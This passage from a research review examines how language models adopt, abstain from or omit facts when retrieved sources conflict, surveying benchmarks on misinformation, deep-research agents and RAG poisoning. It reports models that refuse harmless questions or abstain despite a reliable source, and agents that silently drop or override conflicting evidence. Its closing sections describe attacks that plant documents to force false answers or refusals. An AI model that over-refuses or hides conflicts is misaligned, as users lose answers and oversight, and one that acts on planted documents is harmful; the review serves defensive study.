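| False only | 17.9% → 13.9% | 75.4% → 69.4% | 6.4% → 13.2% |
| Gold and false | 77.1% → 42.3% | 21.0% → 12.6% | 1.7% → 44.5% |

When the gold and false passages appeared together, the instruction raised abstention by 43 percentage points, reduced correct answers by 35 points and reduced adoption of false information by 8. In net terms, about four in five of the new abstentions replaced a correct answer.

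The models were largely following the instruction not to use their own knowledge. That knowledge had allowed them to choose correctly, and without it they had no way to choose between two passages that differ only in the answer. A prompt that named the authoritative source would have tested something different and matched the wage example more closely.

With this instruction, abstention averaged 44.5% but varied widely between models. Gemma 3 12B abstained on 99% of the conflicts and Qwen3 8B on 92%, while Llama 3.1 8B abstained on only 11% and Qwen3 32B on 7%.

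Accuracy also fell when the gold passage was the only one provided, as the models chose wrong options more often. Abstention stayed below 1%, so caution does not explain the loss. Most of the loss came from Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, which got 78% and 81% right, while the other four models got at least 93%. The instruction changed several things at once, so it is unclear which one caused the loss.

Under the same instruction, models abstained 77.9% of the time when given only an out-of-scope passage and 13.2% of the time when given only a false one. This contrast is much like the one between missing and misleading evidence in GRAB-RAG. As in that experiment, models that repeated the false answer were obeying the prompt, which told them not to correct the passage.

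### When the model has no knowledge of its own

In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied teams of AI agents that keep notes in a common store, where one agent's mistake can mislead every agent that reads it later. They used invented facts so that models could not rely on what they had learned in training. In the live part of their Correlated Promotion Benchmark (CPB), six agents read documents and propose claims over six rounds, and an admission policy decides which claims enter the store. Another model, the consumer, then answers a question. Its prompt describes the store as "vetted beliefs" and tells the consumer to use only the store and to reply "unknown" if the store does not contain the answer.

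In one scenario, one agent reads that the Croften county board has appointed Petra Kyle as its head, while another reads that it has appointed Maro Dain. Two rounds later, a third agent receives a document saying that local records confirm Kyle's appointment. The same model plays the agents and the consumer. Li and colleagues ran the benchmark with Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Opus 5.

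The consumer abstained in all 1,551 tests in which the policy had admitted nothing. When the store held one false claim and no true one, the four models repeated the false claim 97% to 99% of the time. They could hardly have done better, because they had no other information and the prompt described the store as reliable. Comparison with stores that also held a true claim is more useful. The table gives the share of answers that stated only the false value, with all four models combined.

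| False claims in the store | No true claim | True claim also present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% of 553 | 15% of 160 |
| 2 | 95% of 22 | 0% of 8 |
| 3 or more | 89% of 57 | 42% of 24 |

Adding a single true claim cut adoption of the false value from 98% to 15%. Another 46 of the 160 answers gave both values. With these included, the false value appeared in 60% of Qwen's answers, 43% of Gemma's, 33% of Llama's and 16% of Opus 5's. The prompt limited replies to ten words, which left little room to explain which value was better supported.

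All the tests that included both a true and a false claim came from scenarios like the one about the county board, in which a later document confirmed the true claim. The consumer may therefore have seen the true claim more than once, or in wording that mentioned official records. Li and colleagues did not test a true claim without such advantages.

The rise to 42% with three or more false claims suggests that repetition can lead models to adopt a false claim over a true one, but it comes from only 24 tests. A small experiment with ordinary passages gives this mixed support. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, gave two models three passages per question and replaced zero to three of them with false ones. The prompt told the models to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted. The figures below are each model's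 error rates on the questions it had answered correctly without passages.

| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 42% |
| 1 | 42% | 48% |
| 2 | 46% | 58% |
| 3 | 57% | 56% |

GPT-4o's error rate rose most when a false passage replaced the last true one. Llama did no better with one true passage and two false ones than with three false ones. These results cover only 74 questions for GPT-4o and about 50 for Llama, and both models made many errors even with no false passages. Yigit-Sert retrieved the true passages automatically, so some probably did not contain the answer. The error rates also include replies that merely failed to state the correct fact.

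### Health questions with realistic documents

Real misinformation is usually argued at length, unlike the short passages differing in one value that make for a clean experiment. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) used web documents about medical treatments, each marked as helpful or harmful by human assessors. They added adversarial documents that language models wrote by rewording harmful documents or inverting the facts in helpful ones. They asked 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about other treatments.

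The table gives the share of answers that took the correct position on the 27 questions about other treatments, when the question was neutrally worded and the model had at most one document.

| Model | No document | Helpful document | Harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% |

A single harmful document brought all three models below 50% on subjects where developers train models to resist misinformation. The models did better on questions about COVID-19, perhaps because that training had concentrated on the pandemic.

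Amirshahi and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 mixed evidence. They paired a helpful document with a harmful or adversarial one in both orders, and built sets of ten passages in which either eight were helpful or eight were harmful. They conclude that adversarial documents substantially reduce accuracy but that a model can remain robust when helpful evidence is also present. This agrees with the experiments on short passages. However, they measured only whether the answer takes the correct position, so their results do not show whether a model that failed adopted the false information or abstained.

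A reliable document can also counter a false belief in the question. Without documents, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the same 27 questions fell from 88.9% to 66.7% when the user assumed the wrong answer, for example by saying that a doctor had recommended an ineffective treatment. With a helpful document, its accuracy on these questions was 93.0%.

### Recognising a better source and acting on it

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, gave models clear signs of which source to trust. They generated documents in the style of outlets ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the *New York Times* to the forum 4chan and a fan-fiction site, and labelled each with a web address. The documents described invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so the models again had no prior knowledge of the subjects. The prompt also told the models to judge the quality of their sources and discard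 the less trustworthy ones.

The test has three tasks:

- **Ignoring dubious sources:** only an unreliable document contains the answer, and the model should abstain.
- **Resolving contradictions:** a reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures, and the model should give the reliable one.
- **Active filtering:** a reliable and an unreliable document each contribute a different fact, and the model should write a summary without using the unreliable one.

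The following table gives the error rates when the unreliable source is fan fiction and the reliable source, in the tasks that have one, is *Britannica*.

| Model | Fan fiction alone | Contradiction | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

When fan fiction was its only source for a figure, OpenAI's o3 almost always answered from it, but when *Britannica* gave a different figure, o3 nearly always preferred *Britannica*. The model evidently distinguished between the sources, but it used that distinction to choose between two answers and not to reject the only one available. The prompt told models to ignore untrustworthy sources and to abstain if they were not confident. The objection to GRAB-RAG, whose instruction mentioned only whether there was enough information,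 therefore does not apply here.

The summary task shows a limit to the protection a reliable source gives. *Britannica* did not mention the fan fiction's invented fact, so it did not contradict it, and o3 included that fact in nearly half of its summaries. In the wage example, the official record would protect a model against the altered page's minimum wage figure, but not against an invented rule on that page about a subject the record does not cover. The ranking of the two outlets was the same in both tasks, so the difference in results probably comes from whether the documents disagreed, although writing a summary is also harder than answering one question.

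Models can identify the better source and still not use it. Ahdritz and Kleiman report that every model they tested could correctly say which sources were better when asked. In its reasoning for one summary, Gemini noted that fan fiction is creative writing and needs corroboration, but it then named a grant programme in the summary that appeared only in the fan fiction.

Gemini also abstained when it had a usable source. To check their results on real text, Ahdritz and Kleiman paired fake news stories with Reuters articles on the same subject and inserted a contradictory detail, such as the colour of Colin Powell's shirt. Gemini's error rate was 24%, and Ahdritz and Kleiman report an abstention rate of 22%. If both are shares of all its answers, almost all of its errors were abstentions. When asked to explain, Gemini typically replied that the documents conflicted and that the Reuters article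 was more trustworthy, but it still declined to give the detail from Reuters.

By contrast, o3 rarely abstained. On the generated documents, its error rate was between 1% and 8% in 11 of the 12 pairings of a reliable outlet with an unreliable one. The scoring counts "I don't know" and the unreliable figure as the same error, which hides the difference between the two models. Gemini often abstained when its sources supplied the answer, but it was also the only model to abstain on a substantial share of questions with no reliable source. Both models date from 2025, so the contrast is more useful as an example of two patterns of failure than as a guide to current products.

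### Source labels, stated accuracy and tool results

The SMeL Test changes a document's style along with its web address, whereas Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, changed only the source to which the prompt attributed a claim. They took exam questions that Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna had answered correctly, and added a statement endorsing a plausible wrong option. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when the user offered it as a personal belief. Adoption also rose with the source's supposed accuracy on earlier questions.

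In one experiment, the user endorsed one wrong answer and an outside source endorsed another. The researchers swapped the two answers in a second run so that a difference in plausibility could not explain the result. When models changed their answer, they more often chose the one from the source that the prompt presented as trustworthy. Both answers were wrong, so the experiment shows which source models favor but not whether they would choose a correct answer over a false one.

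The models responded to credentials that were only a sentence in the prompt. This is useful when the system adds accurate labels, but the author of a false page can also call it official. On a set of questions where half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted 27% of those from credible sources and Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. Opus 5 was therefore harder to mislead, but it also rejected many correct suggestions.

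The channel a claim arrives through can also act as a label. Many systems let a model call a tool, such as a database lookup, and return the output in a special type of message. Shapira and colleagues found that a wrong answer from a lookup tool was especially persuasive, but that most models were nearly as likely to adopt it when the user merely reported the tool's output.

*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) examined the channel more closely with Claude Opus 5. Each prompt asked for the colour code of an invented item, and the model could answer AMBER, ORCHID, SABLE or ABSTAIN. For the first of three studies, the table shows how often the model gave the code in the prompt and how often it abstained.

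| How the code reached the model | Gave a false code | Gave a true code | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code in the prompt | 0 of 24 | 0 of 12 | 36 of 36 |
| Earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 22 | 0 of 12 | 34 of 34 |
| Tool result | 14 of 24 | 11 of 12 | 11 of 36 |
| Tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 | 3 of 12 | 18 of 36 |

The tool result seems to have influenced the model much more than the assistant's earlier statement did. A second study found the same difference, though Opus 5 gave the false code in only 7 of 24 cases with a tool result, half the rate found four days earlier. However, the prompt in both studies had told the model to retrieve the record in the tool result. In a third study, Bronder announced two records in advance, one in a tool result and one in ordinary text, and varied which one contained the false code. Opus 5 gave the false code in 57 of 60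 cases when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the text. Telling the model that a record was relevant to the task therefore seems to have mattered more than the type of message.

With the "unchecked" label, the model gave fewer true codes but no fewer false ones. This contrast is partly an accident of how the table divides the cases, because the correct code was never in the conversation and so true and false records looked alike to the model. Across both kinds of record, the model followed 25 of 36 ordinary tool results and 18 of 36 labelled ones. The label may have made the model somewhat more cautious about all records, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. In either case, a general warning gives a model no way to tell a true record from a false one.

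None of the three studies put a true record beside the false one. In an earlier run, Bronder gave Opus 5 a tool for checking the code against a reliable source. The model used it in all 144 conversations and adopted none of the 96 false codes. That run also changed other parts of the prompt, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the tool. It does show that this model will look for a better source and follow it when it has a tool that makes checking easy.

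### Filtering by source type

A system can filter sources first instead of relying on the model to weigh them. The most successful policy in CPB, excluding versions given information no real system would have, is a gate on source type that Li and colleagues call the governance rule. The gate admits a claim to the store if the claim is up to date, is supported by a source labelled as authoritative, such as an official register, and is not contradicted. It abstains if a contradiction is unresolved and postpones the decision in other cases.

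With this gate, the consumer gave a false answer in 6% to 9% of runs, compared with 32% to 47% when the store accepted every claim. In runs that had a correct answer, the consumer gave it 58% to 65% of the time, compared with 65% to 77% without a gate. The loss was concentrated in scenarios that combined a background fact with a later report depending on it, where the consumer was never right. It was right 90% of the time in scenarios that supplied an authoritative document.

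The gate depends on correct labels. When Li and colleagues planted a reworded copy of a false claim and labelled it as web text, the consumer never adopted the claim. Adoption rose to 70% when they labelled the copy as a register document. The gate also blocked true claims whenever their only support was labelled as web text. It would keep out the altered wage page only if the page's author could not make it appear official.

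A policy that required two independent sources removed exact copies but counted a reworded copy as a second source, and the consumer then repeated the falsehood in about two-thirds of runs. Even perfect detection of copies did not solve the problem, because two independent sources can both be wrong.

Li and colleagues also tested different language models as judges of each claim, showing each model the cited documents and their types. Qwen3.5 9B admitted every claim. Opus 5 reduced false answers from 44% to 19% of runs, but correct ones also fell, from 73% to 40%, so it mainly admitted fewer claims. Only Llama 3.1 8B improved both measures, reducing false answers from 47% to 22% and raising correct ones from 68% to 78%.

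### Effects on adoption, abstention and omission

Models generally adopt a falsehood less often when a reliable source contradicts it, but in each of the main experiments something else also favoured the truth: the model's own knowledge in *MisleadQA*, the outlet's reputation in the SMeL Test, and a later confirmation of the true claim in CPB. None of the experiments tested a contradiction between two unlabelled sources on a subject unknown to the model. In that situation, a model could pick the right figure only by luck, and the best reply would be to abstain or report both figures.

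Contradiction alone led to little abstention. When the false passage came first, the models in *MisleadQA* gave the true answer 59% of the time and the false answer 38% of the time, and abstained less than 3% of the time. This does not refute the idea that models use a single threshold for deciding whether to answer, because the plain prompt mentioned no penalty for a wrong answer. It is also unclear from the answers whether the models registered the conflict internally.

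The results for o3 and Gemini are harder to explain by caution alone. Both could tell good sources from bad, but o3 rarely declined to answer even when its only source was fan fiction, while Gemini sometimes declined even when it had a source it called more trustworthy. Making o3 abstain more often might stop it from repeating the fan fiction, but the same change would increase Gemini's abstentions, which were already its main error on the news articles. Gemini instead needed a rule for acting on its own judgement of the sources.

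These experiments provide almost no evidence about omission, since most again asked for a single answer. The SMeL summaries could omit facts, but they were scored only on whether they included the unreliable one. A summary that left out both the reliable and the unreliable fact would have received a perfect score.

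## Omission in long answers, summaries and research reports

Most of the experiments above used questions with a single value as the answer, so a model could not omit part of the answer. A model asked to explain everything the shop owes its staff can leave out the wage, describe the overtime rules and still produce an answer that looks complete.

A model that is free to give a longer answer may still not mention that its sources conflict. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, hid two contradictory sentences in a collection of news articles. For example, the sentences named different people as the original singer of an invented band, and the prompt asked for the singer's full name and nothing else. With about 1,000 words of articles, GPT-5.2 gave a single name in all 2,400 trials. These answers are not omissions in the sense used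 here, because the prompt ruled out a fuller answer and neither sentence had more authority. But when the researchers dropped the restriction in a smaller set of trials, the models still did not mention most of the conflicts.

*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents whose memory conflicted with their written procedures. In 887 runs the agent resolved the conflict by calling a tool, and 876 of those runs contained no text, since a tool call has no place for an explanation. But even in the 506 runs that did contain text, the agent mentioned neither the contradiction nor the source it had overridden 70% of the time.

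### Checking an answer against required facts

Researchers find what an answer omits by splitting the authoritative source into small facts that a good answer should contain and checking for each one. Suppose the official record yields four required facts: the minimum wage is $14.20, overtime starts after 40 hours a week, overtime pays one and a half times the normal rate, and the lowest legal overtime rate is therefore $21.30. The table shows scores for three answers that describe both overtime rules correctly but treat the wage differently.

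| What the answer does about the wage | Required facts present | States $11.75 | Tells the reader a figure is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions only "the state minimum wage" | 2 of 4 | No | No |
| Gives $11.75 | 2 of 4 | Yes | No |
| Says it could not confirm the current figure | 2 of 4 | No | Yes |

All three answers score 50%, although one omits information, one adopts the planted value and one abstains on a single point. Counting missing facts therefore shows that an answer has a problem, but not which of the three it is. To tell them apart, a grader also has to check whether the answer contains the planted value and whether it openly admits the gap. A single gap can also count twice, because an answer without the wage can't give the overtime rate that depends on it.

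A metric that checks only the claims an answer makes would not penalize omissions. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a response that scored slightly higher on precision, the share of its claims that were true, possibly because it was shorter and left out details such as a birth date. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025), one method raised the precision of Llama 3.1 70B's summaries of legal cases from 46.7% with a simple prompt to 57.1%, but lowered fact recall, the share of reference facts that the summaries covered, from 37.3% to 35.6%.

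The hardest part of measuring omission is deciding which facts an answer must include. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) calls it practically impossible to fix a definite list of these facts, and compares three methods that work without one. The first splits the sources and the answer into small facts and matches them, the second turns the facts into questions with known answers, and the third asks a language model what is missing.

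Asking a model what is missing works poorly on medical notes, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). Model judges did better when they had a list of concrete facts to look for. However, a standard method that extracted about 62 facts from each consultation and flagged any note missing even one also flagged 98.7% of the notes with nothing wrong. When the method allowed for some missing facts, it caught 20.9% of notes with an omission at a false-alarm rate of 10.0%. The best method in the paper caught a little over a third. Reported omission rates therefore depend heavily on the checker, and a low rate may only mean that the checker missed omissions.

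In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) test for omissions without asking a judge. They change one fact in the source, keep the summary as it is, and measure how much the change lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. Changing a wage of $14.20 to another figure should make a summary that covers the wage less likely, but should matter little for one that never mentions it. They tested this on 80 pairs of summaries, one covering a fact and the other omitting it, and caution that the signal also depends on wording.

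### Omission without a planted falsehood

Summaries leave out a lot even when nobody has tampered with the sources. Lin and Welch (2026) report in *OmitEHR* that omission is now the most common failure found in evaluations of AI summaries of patient records. They trained a detector on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used, so that it learned which sentences from a record clinicians tend to keep. The detector flagged important sentences that an AI summary did not cover. Two board-certified clinicians reviewed 25 hospital admissions and confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, counting any that at least one of them accepted. The true number is probably higher, since the detector surely missed some.

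*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), which tests commercial chatbots on Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, has the most detailed fact lists. Experts wrote 120 professional questions and broke the reference answers into 5,414 checkable statements, about 45 per question. One question, which asks for a financial model of a $6 billion acquisition, has 49 statements. For example, the answer must put the target company's base-year operating earnings (EBITDA) at $420 million and its tax at about $98 million. Three language models vote on whether each statement appears in a chatbot's answer.

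GPT-5.5 Thinking satisfied 59.3% of the statements, Claude Opus 4.7 56.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 45.7%. Shaik and colleagues found that the chatbots failed statements by leaving figures out, inventing them, using the wrong formula or making arithmetic errors. All of these count equally as failures, so the share of failed statements is not an omission rate.

In one case described by Shaik and colleagues, a model was asked for a table showing the percentage of shares whose holders a company had contacted before and after its annual meeting, in two consecutive years. The model filled in "N/A" for the earlier year, although the company's proxy statement clearly gave the values. This is closer to abstention than to ordinary omission, because the model marked the gap instead of leaving the cell blank. Readers can see that the figure is missing, but they may wrongly conclude that the documents don't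 contain it and not look for it. Shaik and colleagues list the case under failures to draw on several documents at once, and give no rate for it. Nothing in their description suggests that another document contradicted the missing values, so this error does not require a disputed fact.

These results complicate any study of omission under conflict, because a model that leaves the official wage out of a long answer after reading the altered page might have left it out anyway. To find out whether the contradiction mattered, researchers have to run the same task without the altered page and compare the answers.

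### Reports written from conflicting documents

In September 2025, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (*ConflictScore*, 2026) asked Perplexity, a product in use, whether everyone should get vaccinated. It retrieved reliable documents with differing views but replied that vaccination was strongly recommended for everyone, without mentioning exceptions such as severe allergies.

Researchers gave three models sets of web passages that disagreed on 100 contentious questions and asked for a three-paragraph report on each question. They split the reports into single claims and counted those that at least one passage supported and at least one contradicted. With a plain prompt, such claims made up 51% of the total for GPT-5.4 Mini, 53% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 54% for Qwen3 32B. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and point out conflicts changed each share by less than two percentage points,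 and Qwen's went up.

However, the score is a poor guide to omission. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a report that says "one source claims X and another claims Y" may count as making two contested claims, even though it omits neither. A report that avoided every disputed point would get a perfect score. The task also had no version with the contradicting passages removed. And its questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, often have no authoritative answer that a report could omit.

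*DRNOISE* (2026) does compare results with and without a false document, but at an earlier stage. It tests research agents, which run their own searches before answering. In each of its 100 tasks, no single true document states the answer, so the agent must work it out from scattered records, such as delivery logs and certification dates. Two separate chains of records lead to the answer. The second version of each task adds one ordinary-looking document that states a wrong answer outright. The table shows the results for an agent running on GPT-5.4.

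| | Without the false document | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of searches | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Tasks where the agent found at least one true record | 100 | 100 |
| Tasks where it found a complete chain of records | 45 | 16 |
| Correct answers | 81 | 12 |

In *DRNOISE*, the agent gave the planted answer on 68 of the 81 tasks it had previously got right. It also stopped searching sooner and gathered less of the true evidence, so it would have had fewer correct facts to put in a report. But the tasks ask for a short answer, so *DRNOISE* measures the evidence an agent collects, not whether it leaves out facts it has found.

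The same paper suggests that search accounts for most of the damage. When GPT-5.4 received all the records instead of having to search for them, it answered all 100 tasks correctly without the false document and 91 with it.

### False conclusions in deep-research reports

"Deep research" products run many searches, take notes and write a long report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted false documents in that process on 100 research tasks. For each task, a language model invented a specific false conclusion, usually with figures. One such conclusion was that a 2024 release of a chemistry program added a setting that improves certain simulations by at least 17.3%. The model then wrote documents supporting the conclusion, with apparent sources ranging from leading institutes to hobbyist forums and styles ranging from research papers to social media posts.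 The researchers kept only the 5,933 documents that five models with web search all judged misleading.

They inserted the documents into the search results that two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, received. They could not alter Gemini Deep Research's search, so they supplied the documents as local files and left its web search on. They did not publish the documents online. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion, so quoting or rebutting it did not count.

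Without planted documents, no report from the open-source systems reached the false conclusion. One planted document raised the average rate to 54.7%. Adding more had little further effect, with the rate peaking at 61.0% with three documents and falling to 58.3% with five. Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. All three models running the open-source systems had been among the five checkers, so they had classified every planted document as misleading when that was their only task. They still endorsed the false conclusions in more than half of their reports.

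When the documents appeared mattered far more than their rank in the search results. Adoption averaged 40.5% when they appeared in the first search and 85.5% when they arrived after the last one, just before the agent wrote its report. Agents in the late condition had already finished their research undisturbed, so a shortened search cannot explain the result. Zhu and colleagues suggest that when agents see the false material earlier, their later research can challenge or displace it.

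The study scored only adoption, so it is unknown whether the reports also lost correct findings. A report that did not adopt the false conclusion might have rebutted it, given the right answer without mentioning it, or avoided the subject. A high adoption rate also doesn't imply that the reports left out anything true. Some of the false conclusions concern methods or events that don't exist, so a report can add them to an otherwise accurate account, much as models added the fan fiction's invented fact to summaries in the SMeL Test. The existing data may be enough to check for omissions, because each task also has a report written without planted documents. One could list the correct findings in that report and count how many also appear in the reports written with planted documents.

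This gap matters more because both of the study's defences allow claims to be deleted silently. The first is a prompt telling the agent to qualify a claim, mark it as uncertain or "leave it out" if the evidence for it is weak, outdated or conflicting. For DeerFlow, this lowered adoption from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. The second defence uses another agent to correct, qualify or remove doubtful claims in the finished report, which gave rates of 20–58%. In the wage example, the altered page makes the evidence about the minimum wage conflicting, so an agent could follow the prompt by dropping the true $14.20, and this would count as a success when adoption is measured.

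### Possible causes of omission

No published experiment appears to have given a model the same authoritative source with and without a contradicting document and counted the facts missing from a long answer. The cause of omission when sources conflict has therefore not been isolated. Each of the three main possible causes has some indirect support.

Limited attention to long input is the best documented cause of omission. When Östling and Kurfalı lengthened their collection of articles from about 1,000 to 25,000 words, the number of trials in which Yi-1.5 9B found neither name rose from 32 to 1,316 out of 2,400. The number rose from 28 to 1,061 for Mistral Nemo but only from 0 to 2 for GPT-5.2, so at these lengths the problem mainly affects small or older models. Newer models can still lose accuracy on long files when used through chat products. In the Office Comprehension Benchmark, which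 used the public chat interfaces, the accuracy of GPT-5.5 Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro on Word files fell by about 40 percentage points from short documents to long ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 stayed above 80%. The drop may be due as much to how the products read and trim files as to the models.

Selection for relevance or brevity must explain some omissions, since any summary leaves things out. This selection can happen without any conflict between sources, and it fits the clinical results well, because the models produced readable summaries but did not choose the same facts as clinicians. A contradiction could also lead to an omission in this way if a model treats a point on which its sources disagree as too minor or too messy for a short answer.

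An omission counts as avoidance only if the model detects the conflict and leaves the disputed fact out because of it. The closest evidence comes from Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*. They gave five recent models documents supporting wrong answers to questions the models could answer correctly without them, and asked for a choice with a short justification. Only about a third of the replies mentioned the conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models mentioned it considerably more often in their reasoning, which users often don't see, than in the justification. Where only the reasoning mentioned it, the model had evidently detected the conflict but left it out of the justification.

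That is not enough to show avoidance. The replies left out a warning that the document clashed with the model's own knowledge, rather than a fact from an authoritative source, and most simply adopted the document's answer. Inattention could also plausibly explain many of the replies that didn't mention the conflict. When Luo and colleagues set the models realistic writing tasks, the share of responses that flagged the conflict fell from nearly all for the least plausible documents to about a quarter for the most plausible. Reasoning text is also unreliable evidence of what a model noticed, since Claude mentioned the conflict more often in its justification than in its reasoning.

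*Silent Arbitration* (2026) found a larger gap with conflicting instructions instead of documents. Models told to adopt two incompatible personas raised the conflict in 96% of replies when asked whether the two were compatible, but half of their ordinary replies mentioned no tension. The direct question may have prompted them to look for a problem they had not considered while doing the task.

An experiment could separate the three causes by keeping the official record fixed and changing only the page beside it. That page would give the altered wage of $11.75, agree with the record on $14.20, or cover an unrelated topic, and all three versions would be the same length. The model would write a full explanation of the shop's obligations each time, and the researchers would record whether it gave the correct wage, gave a false one, said the wage was uncertain, or left it out without saying so.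 They would also count missing overtime rules, which none of the pages disputes.

| Cause | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Limited attention | The wage goes missing more often in longer inputs or at certain positions, whichever page is beside the record |
| Relevance or brevity | It goes missing less often when the answer may be longer or the question asks for the wage by name, again whichever page is present |
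| Avoidance | It goes missing more often with the altered page than with either of the others, while the overtime rules do not |

It is essential to count false wages separately from missing ones. If the altered page leads a model to write $11.75 in answers that would otherwise have left out the wage, omission will fall as adoption rises, and researchers who counted only missing facts could conclude that the contradiction had helped.

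A follow-up question could help explain why a model left a figure out. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) asks for the same five facts in five short questions and in one long one, and the same could be done with documents in the prompt. If a model leaves $14.20 out of the long answer but gives it when asked directly, it had the figure available. This would be evidence against the strongest form of the attention account but not a weaker one, because a direct question also tells the model what to look for. An experiment on research agents would have to supply the documents directly, as *DRNOISE* did in one condition. Otherwise, an agent that searched less and never found the figure could appear to have omitted it.

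## Attack studies that aim at different failures

Some security researchers plant documents in a search system's database to make the model decline a question, and others do so to make it give a particular false answer. If each kind of document reliably causes the intended failure, abstention and adoption have at least partly separate triggers, and a defence against one may do little against the other.

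### Documents that make a model decline

One planted document can stop a system from answering a chosen question, as Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov showed in *Machine Against the RAG* (2024). The model normally read that document alongside four untouched ones. Across six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the researchers' main method blocked answers to 28% to 73% of the questions that the system had answered before the attack. The models typically replied that they lacked information, or that an answer might be harmful or misleading.

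These abstentions are failures because the prompt usually still contained the evidence the model had previously answered from. The planted document pushed one ordinary document out of the top five, but Shafran and colleagues found that this loss did not explain the refusals. The attack was weaker on larger models. When they aimed it directly at each model, it blocked one of ten questions on GPT-4o and three of ten on both GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Documents prepared against a small model blocked at most 13% of questions on a larger one.

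Shafran and colleagues also argue that existing safety scores don't measure this weakness. Llama 2 7B scored highest of three small models on DecodingTrust, a trustworthiness benchmark that combines measures such as toxicity, privacy and robustness, but the attack blocked its answers most often. A model that avoids harmful output by refusing in doubtful cases may be easier to push into refusing harmless questions. Three models are too few to establish that safer models are more vulnerable, and the models ranked in different orders on other safety benchmarks. But the results support the narrower claim that a good safety score doesn't show that a model resists this attack.

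Retrieved text can also trigger refusals without being written to cast doubt on the answer. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B refused harmless questions much more often as the share of harmful passages in its context rose. A Qwen model given the same kind of mixture rarely refused. Such refusals do not necessarily indicate uncertainty about the facts.

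### Documents that make a model repeat a falsehood

PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues, is the best-known attack that seeks a false answer. It plants five documents for each question. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted passages outnumber those supporting the correct answer. They designed their attack, CorruptRAG, to need only one document per question.

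*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five single-document attacks on eight newer models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. No attack was the strongest on every model, and documents that contained instructions worked best on different models from documents that simply contained false statements. A model's resistance to one kind of false document is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to another. None of the five defences tested gave full protection in every setting.

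Success rates in this literature often overstate adoption. Zhurekbay and colleagues, for example, count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the reply, even if the model quotes it to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026) measured this overstatement in *Prevented is Not Protected*. They planted one passage for each of 100 HotpotQA questions and gave the results to Llama 3 8B, with and without TrustRAG, a defence that filters out suspicious passages and has the model consult its own knowledge.

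| | No defence | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Reply contains the false answer | 60 | 60 |
| Reply endorses the false answer, according to a model judge | 35 | 11 |

The defence had no effect on adoptions measured by text matching. It removed about two-thirds of those measured by endorsement, although the judge was uncertain about another 9 or 10 replies in each column. Dahal and Xiong also read the 20 replies in which the false answer appeared only after they added the defence. In 14 of them, the model questioned or rejected the planted evidence.

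A low attack success rate can also be misleading. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) points out that studies of false-answer attacks usually count a refusal as a failed attack, so a defence can score almost perfectly by declining most questions. None of the papers it reviews reports how often models refused to answer.

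### Both aims in one benchmark

In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) used the same system to test attacks that aim for false answers and attacks that aim for refusals. The system gave GPT-4o mini the five most relevant passages, and GPT-4o mini also judged whether each reply matched the attacker's target. On Natural Questions, seven false-answer attacks succeeded 51% to 97% of the time, and three attacks meant to make the model refuse chosen questions succeeded 59% to 87% of the time.

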